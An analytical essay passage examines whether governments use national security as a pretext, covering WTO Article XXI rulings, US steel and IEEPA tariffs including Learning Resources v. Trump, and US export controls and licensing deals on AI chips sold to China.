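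A narrower order may also last longer. In the Internet Society's data, 83 percent of nationwide shutdowns ended within a day, while blocks on particular services that were still in force had a median age of more than 900 days. That median leaves out blocks that ended quickly, but the contrast makes sense because a government loses little by keeping one service off. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) report in *Deliberately forgotten* that indefinite shutdowns are becoming more common every year. A government would also lose little by keeping an order against one AI model in force, so such an order needs a firm end date more than a national blackout does.

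An order against one company can also be meant to punish or pressure it. In February 2025 Iraqi authorities cut the internet service of a single operator, Korek Telecom, citing unpaid debts and breaches of regulations. Korek called the decision political. In the United States, TikTok went offline for 14 hours in January 2025 because of a law that named its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and that the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. President Trump then delayed enforcing the law for a year while pressing ByteDance to sell to American investors, which it eventually did. The security concern may have been genuine, but a government that considered the app an urgent danger would probably not have let it run for a year during negotiations.

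When a government singles out one company, outsiders can check how it treats that company's competitors, a source of evidence they don't have in a general blackout. If Iraq left other operators with similar debts connected, Korek's complaint becomes much more believable. Similarly, a regulator that stops one AI model because it can help make weapons should have to explain why rival models with the same ability are still running.

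## Tariffs and trade bans defended as national security

In November 1975 Sweden limited shoe imports and told its trading partners that it was protecting national security. The government argued that a neutral country had to be able to make its own footwear in a war. Other governments doubted this, and in 1977 Sweden dropped the limits on leather and plastic shoes.

Sweden's argument had some basis, since soldiers need boots. But almost any product has some use in war, so a government that wants to protect an industry from foreign competition can nearly always find a security reason. A tariff, which is a tax on imports, also raises revenue for the government, unlike a network shutdown, which only costs it money.

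Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to keep most tariffs below agreed ceilings and not to favour one member's goods over another's. These promises go back to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of WTO law. Article XXI of the treaty makes an exception for security.

### Who decides under Article XXI

Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and other military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

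The words "which it considers" make Article XXI at least partly self-judging, and governments disagree about how much the words let a state decide for itself. The narrowest reading lets a state decide only whether its measure is necessary. A broader reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. The broadest also lets it decide whether there is a war or an emergency, which leaves nothing for anyone else to review.

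For decades no tribunal settled whether it could review a government's claim that a trade restriction protected national security. When the United States banned trade with Nicaragua in 1985, it accepted a GATT panel only on condition that the panel would not examine the validity of its security claim or the motive behind it. The panel concluded that it could find the United States neither in breach of the treaty nor in compliance with it.

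### Russia – Traffic in Transit

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it began to restrict Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. From January 2016, it required lorries and trains going from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to enter Russia through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. From July, it banned the transit of many goods. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia replied that no panel could review a security measure, and the United States agreed, although it had imposed sanctions on Russia over the same conflict.

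The panel disagreed in April 2019, in the first WTO ruling on the security exception. The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) divides the decision between the panel and the state:

1. The panel decides whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations. An emergency means armed conflict, a latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not count.
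2. The state decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are real. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more it has to explain.
3. The panel decides whether the measure could plausibly protect those interests. A measure fails only if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe it was meant to protect them.
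4. The state alone decides whether the measure was necessary. The panel does not look for a milder alternative, as EU judges would.

The panel reasoned that the treaty lists the three circumstances to limit what states may do, and that the list would not limit them if each state could decide for itself whether those circumstances existed. It found support in the 1947 negotiations. The American delegation, which drafted the clause, had split over whether to leave everything to the state. One member said it would be better to abandon the whole charter than to let countries escape it on the "simple pretext" of national security, and that member's side won the delegation's vote.

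The 1947 record also gives some support to the United States. An American delegate told the other governments that nobody could accuse a country acting under the clause of violating the charter, although a country harmed by the action could seek redress. American officials now take much the same position.

Russia passed the test despite explaining very little. Its lawyers would not describe the emergency directly. They asked a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, then pointed to a Ukrainian trade document that mentioned the annexation of Crimea. The panel called this explanation "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict. The panel also considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant, so Russia could rely on a conflict it had started. This result is uncomfortable, but a trade panel is poorly suited to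 assigning blame for a war.

Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel accepted that they were a direct response to the agreement taking effect, but called this only a partial explanation, because Ukraine's turn towards the EU was closely tied to the wider crisis. The WTO panel did not ask which purpose predominated, as the European Court of Human Rights would have. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) found obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questioned whether Russia had acted in good faith. The panel's test can hardly detect a pretext during a real conflict, when many commercially useful measures are also plausible security measures.

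A WTO panel can still reject a national security justification. During its diplomatic break with Qatar, Saudi Arabia stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers and declined to prosecute a pirate service that was retransmitting the broadcaster's programmes. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that keeping Saudis away from Qatari companies could protect security, but it could not see how declining to prosecute the pirate service did.

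### The American steel and aluminium tariffs

In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium from most countries. He used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) reports the department's argument that the armed forces and critical infrastructure need steel, that cheap imports were closing American mills, and that this was "weakening our internal economy". The department recommended restrictions strong enough to let steelmakers use about 80% of their capacity.

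The defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote that the military needed only about 3% of American steel production and that defence programmes could get what they required. He agreed that unfairly traded imports harmed national security, but he preferred tariffs on particular countries and worried about the effect on allies. Trump said he would lift the tariffs only if Canada and Mexico signed a new trade agreement, a condition that is hard to explain if Canadian steel itself was the danger. In August 2018 he doubled the steel tariff on Turkey during a quarrel over a detained American pastor, saying that relations with Turkey were "not good at this time".

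A country can reasonably argue for keeping its steel mills open in case of a long war, when its military would need far more than 3% of their output. A subsidy could have kept them open without raising prices for American firms that use steel, including arms makers. A tariff is better for reducing dependence on imports, but that aim makes more sense for Chinese steel than for Canadian steel. The government was fairly open about wanting to help the industry, so it was not using the security claim to hide that aim. Its motives were mixed at best, and its use of the tariffs as a bargaining tool had little to do with steel supplies.

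China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a WTO case against the United States, and the same three panellists ruled for all of them in December 2022. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) notes that the United States argued only in its closing statements that it had acted in an emergency, and that the complainants objected to the timing. The claimed emergency was global excess steelmaking capacity, and the United States cited statements of concern by the G7 and other groups of governments. The panel in China's case was not persuaded that this was an emergency in international relations (WTO, 2022). In its view, such an emergency had to be comparable to a war in its effect on relations between states.

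Because the tariffs failed at this first step, the panels never asked whether the United States had acted in good faith. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) considers what would have happened if the United States had cited China or the war in Ukraine instead. Under the 2019 test, it would have needed a plausible link between that emergency and each tariff, which would have been easier to find for Chinese steel than for Swiss steel. The threshold can also work against honest governments, because a country that is slowly losing an industry it would need in a war may have a real security problem long before there is any emergency.

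### The American reply and the missing appeals body

The United States (2018) had already told the WTO that a panel could do no more than note that it had invoked Article XXI. The USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, submitted in Norway's case, treats the clause as a member's right to take the action it considers necessary. This is a serious argument, since no government will give up a measure it believes its survival depends on just because three trade specialists find it unconvincing. But if every member could decide for itself when the exception applied, any member could exceed its tariff ceilings whenever it chose.

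After the rulings, the trade representative's office said, "We do not intend to remove the Section 232 duties" (NDTV, 2022). WTO members adopt a panel's report almost automatically unless the loser appeals to the Appellate Body, a standing court. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* explains that the United States had blocked all new appointments to the Appellate Body, which stopped functioning in December 2019. A loser can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the court has no judges to hear the case. The United States announced on 27 January 2023 that it would appeal, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* (El-Sabaawi, Weld and Teslik, 2023). China also appealed later that year, after a panel ruled against the tariffs it had imposed in retaliation.

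The United States also proposed that WTO members adopt an interpretation making Article XXI fully self-judging. A country hurt by a security measure could still bring a "non-violation" claim, arguing that a lawful measure has taken away trade it had reason to expect. If it won and received no compensation, it could raise its own tariffs by an equivalent amount. Nobody would have to judge whether the threat was real, and a government that used security as a pretext would still have to offer compensation or face higher tariffs. But so would a government facing a genuine threat, and this would deter a large economy much less than a small one, because a small country gains little by raising tariffs against an economy like the United States.

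### Emergency powers in American law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 also lets American presidents restrict trade if they declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit imports, exports and other dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. No court has to approve the declaration. Most American sanctions rest on this law.

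The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to keep emergency declarations from lasting indefinitely. A Senate inquiry had found four emergencies still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. The new law made each emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it, and required Congress to consider every six months whether to end it.

Neither rule has worked well. Many yearly renewals are not abuses, because letting an emergency lapse could unfreeze the assets of people whom the government still has good reason to sanction. But the deadline puts no pressure on a president who wants to keep the powers, because the president can renew them alone by publishing a short notice. India's fifteen-day limit on shutdown orders has the same weakness.

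Congress could originally end a national emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not override the executive this way, so Congress changed the law to require a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden had already planned to let it expire. In 2025 the Senate voted several times to end emergencies that Trump had used for tariffs, while the House of Representatives adopted a rule that kept its members from forcing a vote.

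In January 2024, 39 of the 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under IEEPA were still in force, and Trump has declared several more since. In the Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts put the current number at "dozens". The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

### Learning Resources v. Trump

Early in 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs coming from Canada, Mexico and China, and later over America's trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese ones, then at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. No president had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for tariffs before. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

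On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. The majority answered that a tariff is a tax, the constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government could not name any other law in which "regulate" includes taxing. When Congress lets a president set tariffs, it says so plainly and usually adds limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) records that the ruling upheld a lower court's decision against both sets of tariffs.

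The dissenters thought it strange that a president could ban a country's goods entirely but not charge a duty on them. Roberts replied that tariffs are different in kind because they raise revenue from American importers. An embargo hurts the economy of the country that imposes it, so a president has some reason to save it for real threats. Revenue can give a president a motive to impose tariffs even without a real threat, and the government told the court that these tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion.

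Roberts also warned that emergencies can offer a "ready pretext" for taking over the powers of Congress, a phrase he borrowed from a 1952 opinion. Only two other justices joined that part of Roberts's opinion. The three gave this warning as a reason to read the law narrowly, and none of them accused Trump of inventing an emergency.

The justices did not decide whether the drug trade or the trade deficits were real emergencies, or whether courts may review an emergency declaration at all. The government had argued that they may not. The justices also did not define the limits of the power to regulate imports, and the majority did not say how importers would get their money back. IEEPA still expressly lets a president prohibit exports, such as those of AI chips. The ruling also left in place the Section 232 tariffs, which the government had by then extended well beyond steel to products including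 kitchen cabinets and upholstered furniture.

Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* reports that the decision removed the legal basis for many of the previous year's tariffs and that Trump responded with an executive order. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the government had collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs and imposed replacements within hours of the decision. It imposed them under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law, which covers serious balance-of-payments deficits. The government's lawyers had earlier told a court that Section 122 had no obvious application to the trade deficits at issue, because a trade deficit is different from a balance-of-payments deficit.

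### Reviewing the threat and reviewing the power

The Supreme Court reviewed whether the law granted the claimed power, without assessing the threat. It could do this using dictionaries and other statutes, and needed no secret evidence. Two American judges took the same approach in 2020, when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. They ruled that IEEPA protects personal communications and the exchange of information, so they did not need to settle whether the app was dangerous.

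This kind of review is poor at catching pretexts because it tests whether the president relied on the right law, regardless of whether the president is sincere. The government can also switch to another law the same day. Still, the switch in February 2026 limited what the government could do. Section 122 caps tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them, whereas under IEEPA the government had claimed that it could set any rate for as long as it liked.

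Judges can review a security claim by checking whether the threat exists. WTO panels did so in the steel cases, and an American court could in principle do the same, because IEEPA requires a threat to be "unusual". The United States has run a trade deficit every year since 1976, so a court could question whether a deficit meets that test. American judges have been reluctant to review threats this way. In 2019 a trade court upheld the steel tariffs but admitted that a president might use Section 232 to act in ways reserved for Congress, and that its limited review would prevent it from discovering this.

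Judges can also ask whether a measure deals with the threat, without deciding how serious the threat is. The same trade court did this in May 2025, when it held that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" the declared threat, as IEEPA requires. It reasoned that taxing ordinary goods does nothing to stop smugglers and only puts pressure on foreign governments. The weakness of this reasoning is that many sanctions work through pressure. President Carter froze Iranian assets in 1979 partly to have something to trade for the American hostages, and few people would call that a pretext.

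A narrower test would be whether the tariff puts pressure on a government that can do much about the threat. In the 2024 fiscal year, American officers seized more than 21,000 pounds of fentanyl at the Mexican border and 43 pounds at the Canadian one. Seizures are an imperfect measure of smuggling, but the gap is large enough that the American government should have had to explain why Canada faced the same 25% tariff as Mexico.

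## United States export controls on AI chips

For almost three years, the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, like other embargoes, cost the United States money instead of raising it. In August 2025 the government agreed to license some of the banned sales in return for a share of the revenue, and its security argument has been harder to accept since then.

### How a chip control works

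An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a licence for it. The Commerce Department issued the chip controls on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau wanted to limit China's access to chips for those uses.

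In 2022 the United States required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The measure, now called total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, met both conditions.

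A company that wants to sell such a chip has to apply to BIS for a licence. BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless the applicant had an unusually good case.

Under an end-use rule, a seller also needs a licence for less powerful goods if it knows that they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer by its computing power and physical size. BIS can also write to a single company to require a licence for particular sales, without changing the published rules.

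The controls would achieve little if they covered only exports from the United States, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan. BIS therefore also claims authority over chips made abroad if the maker uses certain American technology or software, or a factory that relies on equipment derived from it. This covers nearly every advanced chip factory in the world. BIS applied a stricter version of this rule to 28 Chinese organisations it had already blacklisted, and restricted the sale of chipmaking machines to China.

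### From the A100 to the H20

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with connections slowed to just below the threshold. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in the 2022 rules by dropping the connection-speed condition and adding a limit on processing power per unit of chip area. From November 2023 it also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a processing-power score of only about 2,400 but fast memory, so it was weak for training models and good for running them.

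The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration in January 2025, extended the controls to the whole world and added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and most other countries were each limited to roughly 50,000 top chips through 2027, with exceptions for approved data-centre companies.

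The Trump administration withdrew this rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

The government had separately reversed its policy on the H20. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China, because buyers there might use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. He said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,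 had persuaded him to accept less.

### The H200 and the rules of late 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, and that the United States would receive 25%. The formal rule followed five weeks later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case if the seller meets several conditions:

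- Sales to China may not delay any American order, and may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers to keep banned users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves for China.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also restricting imports of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August the Chinese government let in a limited number for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent.

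On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and that it was not immediately clear how many approved chips had reached China.

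New rules that took effect the same day mostly concern chips outside China. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia by renting them over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It formally repealed most of the January 2025 rule.

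### Evidence for the security reason

BIS had evidence of military use of American chips well before October 2022. In 2015 it blacklisted China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build two supercomputers that BIS believed were used in nuclear weapons work. Researchers at Georgetown University searched the Chinese military's public purchase records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them designed by American companies.

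That number also makes the controls hard to justify by weapons design alone. An army that needs a few hundred chips will probably get them despite the rules. A ban on all buyers fits much better with the threat that China could train frontier models, which takes many thousands of chips, and that its armed forces and spies would then use them. The 2022 rule mentions AI in military planning and electronic warfare, so this threat was part of the stated reason, but it was more a prediction about future models than a finding about existing ones.

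The milder alternative was to ban only military buyers. The United States had tried this since at least 2015, but BIS argued that it no longer worked because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to tell which civilian purchases end up with the army. Smuggling supports this argument. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If sellers cannot keep chips out of a banned country, they are unlikely to keep them from a banned user inside it. However, smuggling is evidence only that Chinese buyers want the chips, and most of those buyers probably want them for commercial AI.

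The Biden administration also behaved as if it believed in the threat. It closed the A800 gap even though this cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, and it spent months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines. The policy has partly survived a change of party. Trump's first administration had restricted chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and his second has kept the most powerful chips out of China and closed the remote-access gap. Two administrations that agree on little else are unlikely to have invented the same reason, though they could both want to keep China behind.

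### Slowing a rival, raising money and bargaining

American officials have sometimes said openly that they want to keep China behind in technology. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in 2021 that the United States had to work with Europe if it wanted to slow China's rate of innovation. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said three weeks before the October 2022 rules that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. He later denied that the controls amounted to a technology blockade and called them narrow. American AI companies gain when Chinese competitors lack chips, but Nvidia, which lobbied hard against the controls, lost heavily.

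These statements do not make the 2022 controls a pretext. Military and economic strength are hard to separate in a technology used for both, and the officials were open about wanting a lead. They seem to have had mixed motives, including a sincere concern for security. The controls seem overbroad if weapons are the only danger considered, but much less so if frontier AI itself is considered the danger.

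The payments are harder to defend because they do not reduce whatever security risk the sales pose. A Chinese missile designer with an H20 is equally dangerous whether or not Nvidia has paid the Treasury 15% of the price. The demand for payment is therefore good evidence that officials were using a security power to raise revenue, even if they also had security reasons for allowing the sales.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and officials added that a complete ban would give the market to Huawei. Huang had said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% under the controls. The strategy is coherent, and the H200 rule includes conditions that a government interested only in money would have had little reason to write. But Trump announced the decision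 and the price five weeks before BIS published its reasons. On the day of his announcement, the Justice Department disclosed that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling or trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of chips to China, including H200s.

BIS's own conduct has also raised doubts. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months and included companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some of these companies to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, so BIS may not have been ignoring the Pentagon in every case. House Democrats are also asking whether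 officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The controls have also become part of trade bargaining. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip in the talks with China, and Lutnick said its release was tied to a deal on magnets. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, a sensible way to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October, BIS suspended the extension for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025), although the subsidiaries were no less of a risk than they had been in September.

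The remote-access rule of November 2026 is some evidence that the US government cared about more than a deal with China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the rule came as Trump was preparing to meet Xi again. He may have wanted something to trade away, but a government that cared only about a deal could also have waited until after the meeting.

The controls have shown mandate drift since mid-2025. The government still uses them against a threat it has good reason to take seriously, but it also uses them to earn money and to win concessions unrelated to Chinese weapons. This makes the security claim less credible even where it is true, because China and American companies now have reason to treat each new restriction as negotiable.

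### China's charge and its own controls

China has said since 2022 that the United States defines national security too broadly and abuses export controls to hold back Chinese companies and keep its technological lead. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization could not review security measures. China's accusation is partly right about the motive, but it leaves out China's stated policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces, which is the main reason the United States does not trust civilian buyers.

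China has used the same argument for its own controls. Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of electric cars, missiles and fighter jets, and China refines around 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, citing national security. Car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan soon had to cut production. On 9 October, ten days after BIS extended its blacklist, China announced that it would also require licences for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. This rule was closely modelled on the American one for foreign-made chips.

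The timing of both steps points to retaliation, although China does have a security interest in keeping its metals out of weapons that the United States might use against it. A ban limited to military buyers would have spared the car makers. American officials condemned the October rule as an attempt to control the world's supply chains, and China had been making the same objection to the chip rules for three years. Under a truce, China suspended the October rule for a year and BIS suspended its blacklist extension, but China kept the April licensing requirements.

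China also used a security argument against the chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States had agreed to allow exports of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden functions that would let someone track the chip or shut it down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence but cited American lawmakers, who had proposed tracking exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology.

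Nvidia had an obvious interest in denying the backdoor claim, and outsiders cannot easily inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors. But Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave them another reason to discourage purchases of the H20. Companies kept using the Nvidia chips they already had. The worry about American control was reasonable, but the claim that the H20 already contained a backdoor remains unsupported.

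### Allies and third countries

Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, and both avoided naming China. The Dutch government said that the machines could contribute to advanced weapons, so it accepted at least part of the American argument. But Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, said in September 2024 that the restrictions were becoming more economically motivated and that the security case was getting harder to make. ASML loses sales because of the restrictions, so his view warrants the same caution as Nvidia's.

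The January 2025 rule annoyed more governments than any other measure because it rationed chips to countries that were not considered threats. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the favoured allies, and Poland, which hosts American troops, was left out. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Capping Polish purchases is a blunt way to stop smuggling through Asia, although defenders of the rule could point out that smugglers buy wherever controls are weakest.

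Singapore and Malaysia have tried to avoid taking sides. Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but in 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. BIS still imposed license requirements on chip exports to both countries in November 2026, citing the risk of diversion.

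### Location checks

If BIS could reliably find out where a chip was, it could use a milder control, allowing more sales to countries like Malaysia and looking for chips that had moved. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties proposed a version in the House. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to check their location, and would require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

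The leading technical proposal uses the speed of light to determine how far away a chip could be. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip holds, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive early, so a chip in Beijing cannot pass as one in Singapore unless someone has extracted its key. Using several servers would narrow the area further. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install.

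A location check reveals much less than an inspection would, because it shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. Even so, a map of every large group of AI chips would interest a country's enemies, and Iran's government has made the same argument about its uranium. The greater risk of abuse comes from features lawmakers might add. Bill Foster, a physicist who supports the House bill, also wants chips that cannot start without a valid licence. Whoever controlled those licences could disable the chips used by a foreign hospital or bank during a trade dispute, and China's complaint about backdoors would then be accurate. A check that reports location but cannot disable the chip, and whose design foreign buyers can examine, would keep most of the enforcement benefit. Some researchers want an international agreement on AI to use similar checks, which no single government would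 run.

### The weak limits in American law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 appears to ban pretexts. Its statement of policy, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, allows the government to use export controls only after full consideration of the economic effects, and only as far as necessary to keep other countries from gaining dangerous military capabilities or to significantly further American foreign policy. A final paragraph allows the power to be used "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed. A French judge of the 1870s could have relied on that sentence to annul controls imposed for other purposes.

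However, the objectives also include strengthening the defence industry, carrying out foreign policy and keeping American leadership in science and manufacturing, which the statute treats as part of national security. An official who restricts chips mainly to keep American companies ahead is therefore arguably pursuing a permitted purpose. No single measure could further all the aims at once, so a court would probably read the paragraph loosely.

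Under the U.S. Code, "no fee may be charged" in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of an export licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. A 15% share of revenue, demanded as a condition of a licence, looks very much like a forbidden fee, although the government could argue that the companies volunteered it. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

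To collect the 25% on the H200 in a legally safer form, Trump imposed a 25% tariff in January 2026 on certain advanced chips entering the United States, using Section 232, the law behind the steel tariffs. Chips made in Taiwan would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. But the H200 rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and requires testing in an American laboratory, so the chips have to be imported, and the tariff paid, before they can go to China. Testing by a trusted laboratory has a real security use, but the requirement also turns an export charge, which would be unlawful, into an import tariff.

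Hardly anyone is in a position to challenge this. Nvidia has little reason to sue BIS, which grants the licences it wants. The U.S. Code also exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The states that defeated the census question in 2019 relied on that law. A challenger can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, but cannot use the ordinary argument that the stated reason was contrived.

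The exemption also means BIS does not have to consult the public before making a rule. BIS issued the H200 policy without consultation, and took comments on the November 2026 rule only after it took effect. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of existing data centres are contestable, but a data-centre company that agrees can do little except write to BIS by 19 January 2027.

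Congress receives information but has no veto. Before changing the export rules, the president must notify one committee in each house and explain why. The commerce secretary must report every year on matters including how the controls affect threats and which licences were approved for blacklisted buyers. The statute also let Mast publish the licence records, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee calls the most detailed disclosure in its history. This was a useful check by a member of the president's own party, but it came after BIS had approved the sales and depended on one chairman's willingness to embarrass the administration.

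### Proposed improvements

The case for court review dates back to at least 1991, when the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, examined an earlier export control law with the same exemption. ACUS's *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991) explains that Congress created the exemption in 1949 for what it thought was a temporary programme. ACUS recommended repealing the exemption and sending all cases to a single appeals court with experience of trade and technology. Judges would still leave BIS wide discretion on military questions, but they could check whether it had followed the statute and whether its facts were right.

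The Conference also proposed rules for secret evidence. BIS would show as much of it as possible to the applicant's lawyers under a court-style confidentiality order. If BIS refused a licence on evidence that it could not disclose, the commerce secretary or a delegate would have to review that evidence personally and certify that it supported the refusal. BIS would also publish important decisions with reasons. These measures would have helped in 2025, when outsiders could not tell what had changed between the H20 ban in April and its reversal in July. But they mainly protect companies that BIS has refused, and a company that bought its licence will not appeal against it.

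Mast has proposed letting Congress block chip sales to China, as it can block arms sales. This would provide a check on overly generous licences, which courts would rarely review. But the president could veto a resolution against a sale, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way.

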